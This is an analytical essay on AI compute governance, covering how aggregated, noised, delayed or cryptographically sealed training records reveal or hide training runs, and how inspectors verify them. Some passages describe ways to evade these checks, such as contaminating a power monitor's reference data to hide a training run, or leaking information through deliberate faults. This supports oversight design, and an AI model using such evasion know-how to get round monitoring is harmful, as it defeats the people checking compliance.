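A developer could combine the records of all its jobs at one site into a monthly total. In the invented log described earlier, the 16,384 main chips would account for 12.2 million chip-hours in July and the same in August. That total reveals an upper limit on the size of any single training run but hides the rollback on August 8 and the weekly evaluations. It also hides the end of pretraining in September fairly well. The chips stood idle for about two days before starting smaller jobs, so the month's total would be only 7% below full use, which could be mistaken for maintenance. Splitting the total by type of work would undo much of this protection, because the rise in inference from 256 to 6,144 chips in November would be obvious.

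Combining figures from several sites makes a single run harder to pick out. For a developer with 200,000 chips, a run on 16,384 chips would be only 8% of the total. The developer's overall capacity would still be visible.

Averaging power readings over each hour removes the dips that mark each training step, and does so more thoroughly than batteries that smooth a site's power. Monthly averages also remove the failures and restarts. But a total for a whole run still reveals its scale. For example, 16,384 chips running for 83 days use 32.6 million chip-hours, however many lines the log has.

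| Records added up over | Scale | Architecture | Progress | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's jobs | Upper limit visible | Hidden | Mostly hidden | Visible if the total separates training from inference |
| One firm's sites | Looser upper limit visible | Hidden | Mostly hidden | As above, but a small launch may go unnoticed |
| Several firms | Hidden from most outsiders, less so from participants | Hidden | Hidden | Mostly hidden, unless one firm dominates |
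| Time, for one run | Visible | Step period hidden | Failures and restarts hidden | Blurred by the length of the reporting period |

### Why totals over several firms protect poorly

Statistical agencies have long known that a total combining several firms' figures can still reveal one firm's figure. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of guidance for such agencies, gives the example of a region with only two mining companies. If the agency publishes the region's total turnover, each company can subtract its own turnover to get the other's.

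A common precaution is to publish a total only if at least three firms contribute to it. That doesn't help if two of them are much larger than the rest, so agencies also use dominance rules, which withhold a figure when the largest contributors make up too much of it. The chapter recommends the p-percent rule. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the agency withholds the total when

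X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

The rule is designed around the second-largest firm, which can make the best guess about the largest. That firm subtracts its own contribution, x₂, from the total, X, and gets X − x₂. This overestimates x₁, the largest firm's contribution, by the smaller firms' combined contribution, X − x₁ − x₂. If that amount is less than p percent of x₁, the guess is too accurate and the agency withholds the total.

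Suppose a regulator wants to publish the total number of chips that four AI laboratories use, and sets p at 10. The table shows two invented ways the laboratories' counts could add up to 3 million.

| | Two large laboratories | More equal laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 1,600,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Laboratory B | 1,250,000 | 900,000 |
| Laboratory C | 100,000 | 700,000 |
| Laboratory D | 50,000 | 400,000 |
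| Total | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| B's estimate of A | 1,750,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Error in B's estimate | 9% | 110% |
| Decision under the rule | Withhold | Publish |

In the first case, the regulator would withhold the total because B could estimate A's fleet to within 9%. A weaker rule, under which no firm may supply 60% of a total, would let the regulator publish it.

The second case passes easily, but the rule assumes that B knows nothing about C and D. In AI, B can look up company filings, announced contracts and satellite-based estimates of data centers. If these sources gave B the sizes of C and D to within 10%, B could subtract those too and estimate that A has between 890,000 and 1.11 million chips. *Magnitude tabular data* describes a similar danger from a financial adviser who works for three of the four companies in a total. A host operator that rents chips to several developers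 is in a similar position, though it sees only the part of each fleet that it supplies.

Agencies can tighten the rule to allow for such knowledge, but they rarely know who knows what. They also have to keep p secret. If B knew that p was 10 and saw the total published, it could conclude that A had at most (X − x₂)/1.1 chips, which is 9% below the upper limit B could calculate without knowing p.

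Readers can also work out a withheld figure by subtracting published ones. In one of the chapter's examples, an agency withholds the production of one subsector but publishes the other two, 47,600 and 8,002, and the sector's total of 56,600. Anyone can work out that the missing figure is 998. Agencies prevent this by withholding a second figure, but with only four laboratories, that may leave little to publish.

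The same thing can happen between reports. If three laboratories report 2.6 million chips one month, and the total rises to 3 million when a fourth joins, the newcomer probably has about 400,000. Existing participants can also learn from changes in the total. If B's use was flat while the total for training fell by 300,000 chips, B knows its rivals' combined use fell by that amount. If A was the only rival large enough to have caused the drop, B has learned when A's run ended.

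### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a way of publishing figures with a mathematical limit on what they reveal about any participant. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except for one participant's data. A publishing method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

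With ε = 1, changing one participant's records can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The limit holds whatever else the reader knows, so B's satellite estimates of C and D would not weaken it, though they do weaken the p-percent rule.

The usual way to protect a total is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The distribution's scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one participant could change the total. This scale is the average size of the error.

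This works well for a census. One person changes a city's population by one, so with ε = 1 the average error is one person. If one AI firm may account for 1 million of 3 million chips, Δ is 1 million and so is the average error. There is a 37% chance that the published total is off by more than 1 million, and a 95% confidence interval would extend 3 million chips either side of it.

Raising ε to 10 cuts the average error to 100,000 chips, which would make the total useful. But it raises the limit on how much a probability can change from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

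Regular reporting makes the problem worse, because the ε values of successive reports add up. If a regulator publishes every two weeks and wants a total ε of 1 for the year, each of the 26 reports gets ε = 1/26, and the average error rises to 26 million chips. That is more than the world's total AI computing power in May 2026, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If the regulator instead used ε = 1 for every report, a rival could average them. If the true total stayed constant, averaging a year of reports would reduce the standard error from 1.4 million chips to about 280,000.

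A regulator could protect single jobs instead of whole firms. A job on 16,384 chips changes the total by only 0.5%, so noise of that size would distort the total only slightly. The noise would make it hard to tell whether that job had run, but it would give almost no protection to the size of each firm's fleet. A training run made up of dozens of such jobs over several months would also get much weaker protection than the formal guarantee for one job.

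### The proposal to publish shares of computation

Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, from November 2026, would have each company report on itself, so no company's data would be hidden in a group total. The aim is to let a company prove that it is slowing down. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping research on AI capabilities at 15% of computation from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The reports are meant for competitors as well as the public, so that both can trust a company that promises to keep to the cap.

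The company would log every workload and publish only the share of computation that went to each purpose. The private log would reveal more than an ordinary scheduler record, because Dean and Larsen also want it to name the model used in each inference job. One of their sample entries names "m6-preview", which sounds like an unreleased model.

The published shares reveal little on their own, but a rival can multiply them by the size of the company's chip fleet, which outsiders can estimate. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2 to $3 per hour for an H100 or equivalent, that would pay for 1.5 to 2.3 million chips running all quarter.

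The estimate is rough because Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing capacity behind those sales but may not be able to move it to research. A rival would therefore need to know whether the company's shares covered those chips.

A company with 2 million H100-equivalents, divided according to the invented shares in Dean and Larsen's example, would have 1.28 million on capabilities research and 380,000 serving customers. The second column below is an invented report for the following two weeks, in which a large training run has ended.

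| Use | First report | Second report | Change in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including training | 64% | 49% | −300,000 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 22% | +60,000 |
| Serving customers, with results reused for training | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Idle | 7% | 19% | +240,000 |

A rival would see that about 300,000 chips had stopped doing research and that most of them had no new work yet. The run used about 300,000 chips if it ended just as the second period began, or about 600,000 if it ended halfway through, because the report averages over two weeks. The rival could tell which from the third report.

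Earlier reports might show when the share for capabilities research had jumped. If it jumped 90 days earlier, 300,000 chips at 40% utilization would have performed about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rival would also know the end date to within two weeks. That two-week uncertainty would hardly affect a forecast of the release date, because the time from the end of training to release varies by months.

Several things could hide the end of the run:

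- **New work for the chips.** Reinforcement learning and experiments for the next model also count as capabilities research. In the invented job log, the chips moved from pretraining to what was probably reinforcement learning within two days, so the published shares would barely have changed.
- **A growing fleet.** You finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year. If its fleet grew at that rate, it would expand by 5.5% every two weeks. A constant 1.28 million chips on research would fall from 64% to 61% of the total without any run ending. New racks waiting to start work also count as idle.
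- **A smaller run.** backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, relays a statement from Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Over 90 days, that takes about 32,500 H100s, or 1.6% of a fleet of 2 million. A rival could easily miss a change that small.

Publishing shares would therefore hide architecture and day-to-day progress well, and would hide most training runs of the size Anthropic describes. It would expose unusually large runs, which competitors probably most want to know about. It would also expose things that a scheduler record for a single run doesn't, such as how much of the company's capacity goes to customers. The idle share would interest a host negotiating a new contract.

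### What the proposal offers on secrecy

The plan limits leakage mainly by keeping the detailed log between the company and its auditor. The project descriptions in the public report would reveal little, since they leave out work on capabilities. The company would also publish the ratios it used to convert different chips into a common unit. If those ratios came from its own measurements, they could show rivals which chips it uses most efficiently.

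Public disclosure may not be essential. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), also written for the AI Futures Project, argues for the same scheme. Lifland considers an auditor's verification necessary for nearly every plan to slow AI down, other than switching the chips off, but says public disclosure "isn't as necessary". An auditor could then publish only whether the company had stayed under its 15% cap. A rival would learn far less from a yes or no every two weeks than from six percentages, though it would have to trust the auditor.

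METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already worked under similar conditions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it examined internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing. They still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

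Companies have also begun to publish some figures voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a snapshot of how the company divides its computation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of research computation from July 13 to 20, and research driven by AI took about 12%. A rival can't convert these shares into numbers of chips without also knowing how much of the fleet does research. The figures cover a single week and were two months old when published. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose this measure partly because computation is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify.

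Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further by disclosing pretraining loss, or prediction error, which scheduler records do not contain. OpenAI published the trend for its models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded in December with its own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says laboratories rarely share such data and that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The two companies evidently think some disclosures are worth the commercial cost, at least when a competitor makes the same one.

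### Energy reports in the European Union

The EU already collects confidential figures from individual data centers and publishes totals. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires larger data centers to report annually to a European database. The reports cover energy use, data traffic, water use, reuse of waste heat and renewable energy.

The public can see totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. A 2024 regulation requires the European Commission and national governments to keep each data center's figures confidential, on the grounds that they affect the operators' commercial interests. Some environmental lawyers object to this blanket secrecy, citing the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information held by governments. The treaty lets governments withhold business secrets, but not information on emissions that matters for protecting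 the environment.

Withholding a site's annual energy use does little to protect training secrets. The 16,384 chips in the invented log would use about 20 gigawatt-hours in 83 days, or 2% of the 876 gigawatt-hours that a site drawing a steady 100 megawatts uses in a year. A rival couldn't detect the run from the annual figure or work out when it started. The figure would be more useful to a customer or competitor who wanted to know how much of the site's capacity was idle, since satellite images show only how much power the site could use.

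A country's total can also reveal a single data center's energy use. If a small country had only two data centers large enough to report, either operator could subtract its own energy use from the total to find the other's, as with the two mining companies.

### What totals hide from inspectors

Aggregating records or adding noise can hide a company's training runs from regulators as well as rivals. At 40% utilization, a fleet of 2 million H100s performs about 10²⁷ FLOP in two weeks. A single run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would be 1% of that total, and one at the 10²⁴ limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues would be 0.1%. A company could therefore report its total truthfully and still have broken the treaty's limit many times.

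Auditing the total more carefully wouldn't solve this. Dean and Larsen think additional checks could keep the error in a disclosure to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computation, it is enough for almost six runs at the EU's threshold every two weeks. Such an error matters less for their own plan, which limits the share of computation spent on research rather than the size of any one run.

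The problem grows as developers need less computation for each model. backslashN sees Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring computation, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models.

Somebody has to keep the raw records to enforce a limit on individual runs, and Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts do so. A government could use totals from those records to follow national trends, but it would need to connect a particular job to a particular customer to investigate a suspected violation or trace a harmful system after an incident. Lifland adds that an auditor must check both that the company used the computation the auditor can see as it claims and that it has no other computation hidden elsewhere. The second check requires an inventory of chips as well as a log of jobs.

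The auditor could still publish very little. For a limit on individual runs, it could report how many runs exceeded the limit in the past quarter. Rivals would learn almost nothing about a company's plans from a count of zero. But to get that count, the auditor would have to link up restarted jobs and add up the chip-hours of every large run, so its staff would see the scale and timing of them all.

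## Limiting leakage by delaying or sealing records

An inspectorate that needs the full records of every large run could wait to publish them until they have lost most of their commercial value. It could also make the company commit to its records straight away, so that nobody can alter them, and then examine only a few.

### How long training secrets stay valuable

News that a run is in trouble loses its value to competitors almost as quickly as a release date does. Details of scale and architecture stay useful for longer, about one generation of models, because a rival can act on them only when it plans its next model.

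Suppose the developer in the invented log launched its model on November 20, 2026, and a public database released each scheduler record a fixed time after the event it described.

| Delay | Rival learns that pretraining has ended | Newest records on the day before launch | Computation needed with methods this old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | September 20, 2026 | Inference on 6,144 chips | 1 × |
| Two weeks | October 4, 2026 | Inference on 256 chips | 1.04 × |
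| Three months | December 20, 2026 | 51 days of pretraining on 16,384 chips | 1.3 × |
| One year | September 20, 2027 | Nothing about this model | 2.8 × |

The last column uses RAND's eight-month halving time, so a rival whose methods are d months out of date needs 2^(d/8) times as much computation. These figures measure how fast methods age and don't measure how much a rival could learn from a log.

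A two-week delay protects very little. The rival would have 47 days' warning of the launch instead of 61, and would miss only the final jump in inference on November 12. A three-month delay would hide this launch, but the rival would already know that the run had used at least 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over half its eventual total. Three months would not have been long enough for Muse Spark, which Meta released at least 14 weeks after pretraining ended. A one-year delay would hide nearly everything that matters to a rival planning its own launch.

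Even year-old logs remain useful to a rival because they show a developer's habits, such as how long it usually tests a model before launch. The earlier release forecast from the invented log was uncertain mainly because the rival had to estimate that interval from other companies. With two or three old logs from the same developer, the rival could make a much better guess from a single new clue.

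A regulator could count the disclosure delay from the model's release instead of from each recorded event. The records then wouldn't reveal the launch date in advance, however long testing took. But a developer may abandon a model or keep it for internal use, so the rule would also need a final deadline, such as two years after the run ended.

### What delay has achieved in finance

Financial regulators have long used delay to protect traders. A dealer who buys a large block of bonds from a client has to resell them, and other traders who knew about the block could lower their bids. The American reporting system for corporate bonds therefore publishes most trades within minutes but gives the size of the biggest only as "$5 million+" or "$1 million+", depending on the bond's credit rating. It publishes the exact sizes months later. Under EU rules that began in 2018, national regulators could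 let the size of a large bond trade go unpublished for four weeks.

Delaying publication doesn't always help. Gemmill's *Transparency and Liquidity* (1996) compared three periods on the London Stock Exchange, when dealers had to publish large share trades immediately, after 90 minutes or after 24 hours. The longer delays didn't make trading cheaper, and prices reached their new level just as quickly. Traders may have inferred the trades from the dealers' behavior. AI developers have a similar problem, because delaying a log can't hide a fact the press has already reported, such as the end of GPT-5.5's pretraining.

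Large investment managers in the United States must list their holdings of American shares within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The delay depends on when they bought the shares. A purchase on July 1 can stay hidden for 136 days, until November 14, but one on September 30 for only 45. With any quarterly report on training runs, the delay would vary in the same way, and a developer could exploit this by starting a run just after a reporting date.

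In *Copycat Funds* (2004), Frank, Poterba and colleagues tested how much a copier could gain from mutual funds' disclosed holdings. They took a sample of high-fee American funds from the 1990s, when funds disclosed their holdings only twice a year, and calculated the returns of hypothetical funds that bought the same shares after each disclosure. The original funds did better before fees, so the delay had protected some of their advantage. After fees, the copycats did about as well.

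Shorter delays help other people, though, even when they hurt whoever is disclosing. In 2004 US regulators made mutual funds disclose their holdings quarterly instead of twice a year. *Mandatory Portfolio Disclosure, Stock Liquidity, and Mutual Fund Performance* (Agarwal, Mullally and colleagues, 2015) found that shares held heavily by funds then became easier to trade, while the best-informed funds performed worse.

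Delaying AI records harms the people who would act on them. If companies agreed to slow down, as in the plan for fortnightly reports on computation, a three-month delay in the records would let one company break the agreement for three months before its competitors found out.

### Deadlines in AI rules

The EU has the shortest deadline now in force. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 52*), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or the developer learns that it will.

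Developers should nearly always know beforehand roughly how much computation a training run will use. The European Commission reasons that large runs take "considerable planning" and that companies allocate the chips in advance, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* says developers should estimate the computation before pretraining starts. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

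At 40% utilization, the 16,384 chips in the invented log would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 18 days, on July 17. The developer must have known the size of the run before starting on June 29, so it would have to report by July 13 at the latest. If only the date of passing 10²⁵ FLOP counted, it would have until July 31.

The notice goes to the Commission, not to competitors. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model to the list, so the Commission can wait until the model is on sale. An earlier entry would reveal to rivals that a large model was coming.

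The United States nearly adopted a slower reporting system. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that companies report any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any very large computing cluster. Reports would have been due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each would also have covered plans for the following six months (Federal Register, 2024). BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

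Under that schedule, a company that planned in March to start a run on June 29 would have reported it on April 15, more than ten weeks ahead. A company that made the same decision on April 20 could have waited until July 15, 16 days after the run began. A run as short as Beam's 22-day pretraining could have started and finished between two reports.

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. The law behind the proposal bars the government from publishing such data unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, so even an anonymous summary might have been easy to trace to individual companies.

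The institute LawAI expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed.

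Reports filed promptly can also be wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing rule of this kind includes an independent technical check on the computation companies report or on whether they have reported every run. California's SB 53, which took effect after the federal order ended, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and sets penalties of up to $1 million, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). These penalties may deter false statements, but they don't help regulators detect them.

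### Why a limit needs fresh records

A regulator can't use a report to stop a run if the report arrives after the run has finished. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require developers to report any run above 10²² FLOP before starting it, and an international body could order them to pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. A run at the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 512 H100s about 57 days. If reports were delayed by three months, the order to pause would come about a month after the run had ended.

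Larger clusters leave even less time to catch a violation. The chips in the invented log would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 43 hours. An inspector reading two-week-old records would discover it after the run had used almost eight times that limit.

The inspector needs the records when they are most valuable to a rival, so a delay long enough to protect the company is too long for the inspector. The usual solution is for the company to prove promptly that its records exist and that it can't change them, and for nobody else to read them unless a check requires it.

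### Committing to a record without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment makes this possible. The company runs each record through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different one. There should be no practical way to work backward from the code to the file or to find a second file that matches it.

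A commitment to the fictional job 48213 might look like this, with an invented code:

```
kept by the company
  record       job 48213, 16,384 x H100,
               3 Sep 02:00 to 9 Sep 18:00
  random key   256 bits

published 9 Sep 2026, 19:00
  code         7c1e 09b4 55a0 ... d2f8
```

If an inspector later asks for the record, the company hands it over with the key. The inspector hashes the two together and checks that the result matches the published code.

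The random key is essential because scheduler records are easy to guess. A rival that knew the format and the end time could hash every chip count up to 100,000 with every starting minute in a year. That is about 50 billion guesses, which a single gaming graphics card could test in under a minute. The key makes the number of combinations far too large to search.

A commitment shows that the developer hasn't changed the record since September 9, but not that the record was true then. The developer could have committed to a log that falsely shows the chips were idle, so the inspector also needs evidence from a source other than the developer's scheduling software.

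### Two designs for checking sealed records

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed getting that evidence from the chips. Special firmware would pause each chip at random moments, about once every ten days on average, and copy the part of the model in its memory to the company's storage. It would also save a hash of the copy where the company couldn't alter it. The company would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, settings and regular checkpoints, but give the inspector only hashes of it.

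Inspectors would then pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the saved hashes. For each hash, the company would have to produce a transcript that explained it. Both sides would take the transcript to a cluster they trusted, with no outside connection, and rerun short pieces of the training to see whether they led to the saved copy. The inspectors would learn whether the run had followed the rules without seeing the data or the model.

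Shavit calculated that, for a company with 100,000 H100s, 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run at a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. This assumes the run reaches at least twice the threshold. The inspector could set a lower threshold and inspect chips continuously to catch the run before it finished, but this would take more inspections.

Shavit left open a central problem of how to tell a genuine transcript from a carefully forged one. The design also depends on secure firmware, which many chips already in use lack.

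Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, avoids relying on the chips. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and presents the design as a working draft for a treaty between rival countries. It collects evidence from the network cables:

1. A simple device called a tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, hashes it and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
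2. The company hashes its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else. It stores the original traffic.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The company feeds the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside its own data center. Some of these computers belong to the company, some to the inspector and some to a third party.
5. Each party's computers check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the work and test whether it followed the rules. A result leaves the room only if they all agree.

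If nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as a list of the hashes that passed. The company's confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

Random checks are enough because a cheat has to escape every one of them. If a share p of the records breaks the rules and the inspector opens n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of records contain violations, opening 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of records that must be opened doesn't grow with the size of the data center.

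An inspector looking for a secret training run would find it much more efficiently by sampling random chip-hours than random jobs, because most jobs in a log like the Shanghai laboratory's are tiny. Suppose a developer with 200,000 chips secretly uses 16,384 of them for one run. That is 8.2% of its chip-hours, so an inspector who opened the records for 50 random chip-hours would have a 98.6% chance of finding the run.

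Cankaya's design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips running a finished model can form a group that exchanges little data with the outside. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results constantly, so the inspector must either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap extremely fast links inside it. Cankaya lists several parts the design needs as open engineering problems.

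### A fast alarm with sealed readings

To stop a run in its first hours, the inspector needs a sensor that reacts at once, because checking old records takes too long. The best demonstration so far is Kimpson's single-GPU monitor, which has a median delay of three seconds. Every second, it checks the last five seconds of the chip's supply current, and it raises an alarm when three of the last five checks look unusual.

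In Kimpson's experiment, the inspector receives the raw readings. But the program needs only those readings and a reference recording of permitted work, so it could run in a sealed box beside the chip and send out only alarms. The inspector would then know within seconds that something was wrong, without seeing a power trace that might reveal details of the model.

An alarm means the chip is doing something its operator didn't declare, which may not be training. The monitor's alarm was also on 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, so someone would still have to investigate. Opening the sealed records for the minutes when the alarm was on would be a natural first step.

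The operator's best chance to cheat comes while the inspector records the permitted work. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold completely hid a training run that shared the chip with inference. The monitor still raised no alarms on permitted work. It also caught openly run training more than 99% of the time, so testing it with open training would be unlikely to reveal the contamination. Kimpson concludes that such tests must closely resemble the disguised work they are meant to catch.

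False alarms are the main obstacle to using the monitor on a large cluster. If 16,384 chips each raised false alarms independently, as often as Kimpson's single chip did, the inspector would get about 1,900 an hour. A practical system would have to wait until many chips raised the alarm together, and nobody has yet tested such a system.

The experiment also treated all training as forbidden. To enforce a limit on the size of permitted runs, the inspector would need something else, such as a sealed counter that adds up each run's chip-hours and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the limit.

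### What sealed records still reveal

**The number and timing of commitments can reveal what a developer is doing.** If the developer in the invented log published one commitment for each job, a rival could count 1,150 in the week from October 26 and would guess that final testing had begun. Hashes of network traffic have the same weakness, because traffic rises when a model goes on sale.

The solution is to publish on a fixed schedule. The company could combine its records into a single code every hour and publish it, even when nothing had happened. An hour's wait wouldn't matter much for a run lasting weeks, and the company could still reveal one record later without revealing the others. In Cankaya's design, the company similarly forwards the tap's hashes in batches or at random times.

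In Shavit's design, the company gives the inspector a hashed transcript for each sampled chip. Chips that worked on the same run would have the same transcript, so the inspector could estimate the run's size by counting matches. If 25 of 300 sampled chips matched, the run probably used about 8% of the company's chips, which is about 17,000 chips in a fleet of 200,000, with a standard error of about 3,000. To prevent this, the company could use a different random key for each chip and let the sealed computers do the matching.

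A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, even if each one reveals very little. Suppose an inspector knows that a run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP and can ask whether it exceeded any chosen figure. If each question halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, the inspector would know the true figure to within 1% after ten answers. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance. Cankaya's isolated computers could enforce this by running only programs that both sides had signed.

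An inspector's choice of records can also reveal a suspicion. If an inspector who normally opens records at random asks for 200 from one week in September, anyone who sees the requests will infer that something happened that week. Keeping the requests confidential would hide this from rivals, but not from the company being inspected.

When a developer moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a monitor like Kimpson's would probably raise an alarm until someone added the new work to its reference of permitted work. When Kimpson left one kind of inference out of the reference, the monitor flagged all inference of that kind. The inspector would therefore learn the date of the change from either the alarm or the developer's request to update the reference.

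An inspector's own equipment could also leak information through deliberate faults. Cankaya points out that each fault can carry one bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the model, and suggests investigating if faults exceed an agreed rate. Ten faults could carry as much information as the ten answers above, so the agreed rate would have to be very low.

To answer later checks, a company must keep detailed records that it might otherwise delete. Anyone who broke into that archive would get everything the commitments were supposed to hide. Deleting records after a year would limit the damage, but Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to search old records again with better software that might reveal cheating earlier programs missed. A compromise would be to delete most of the archive after a year and keep a random sample for longer.
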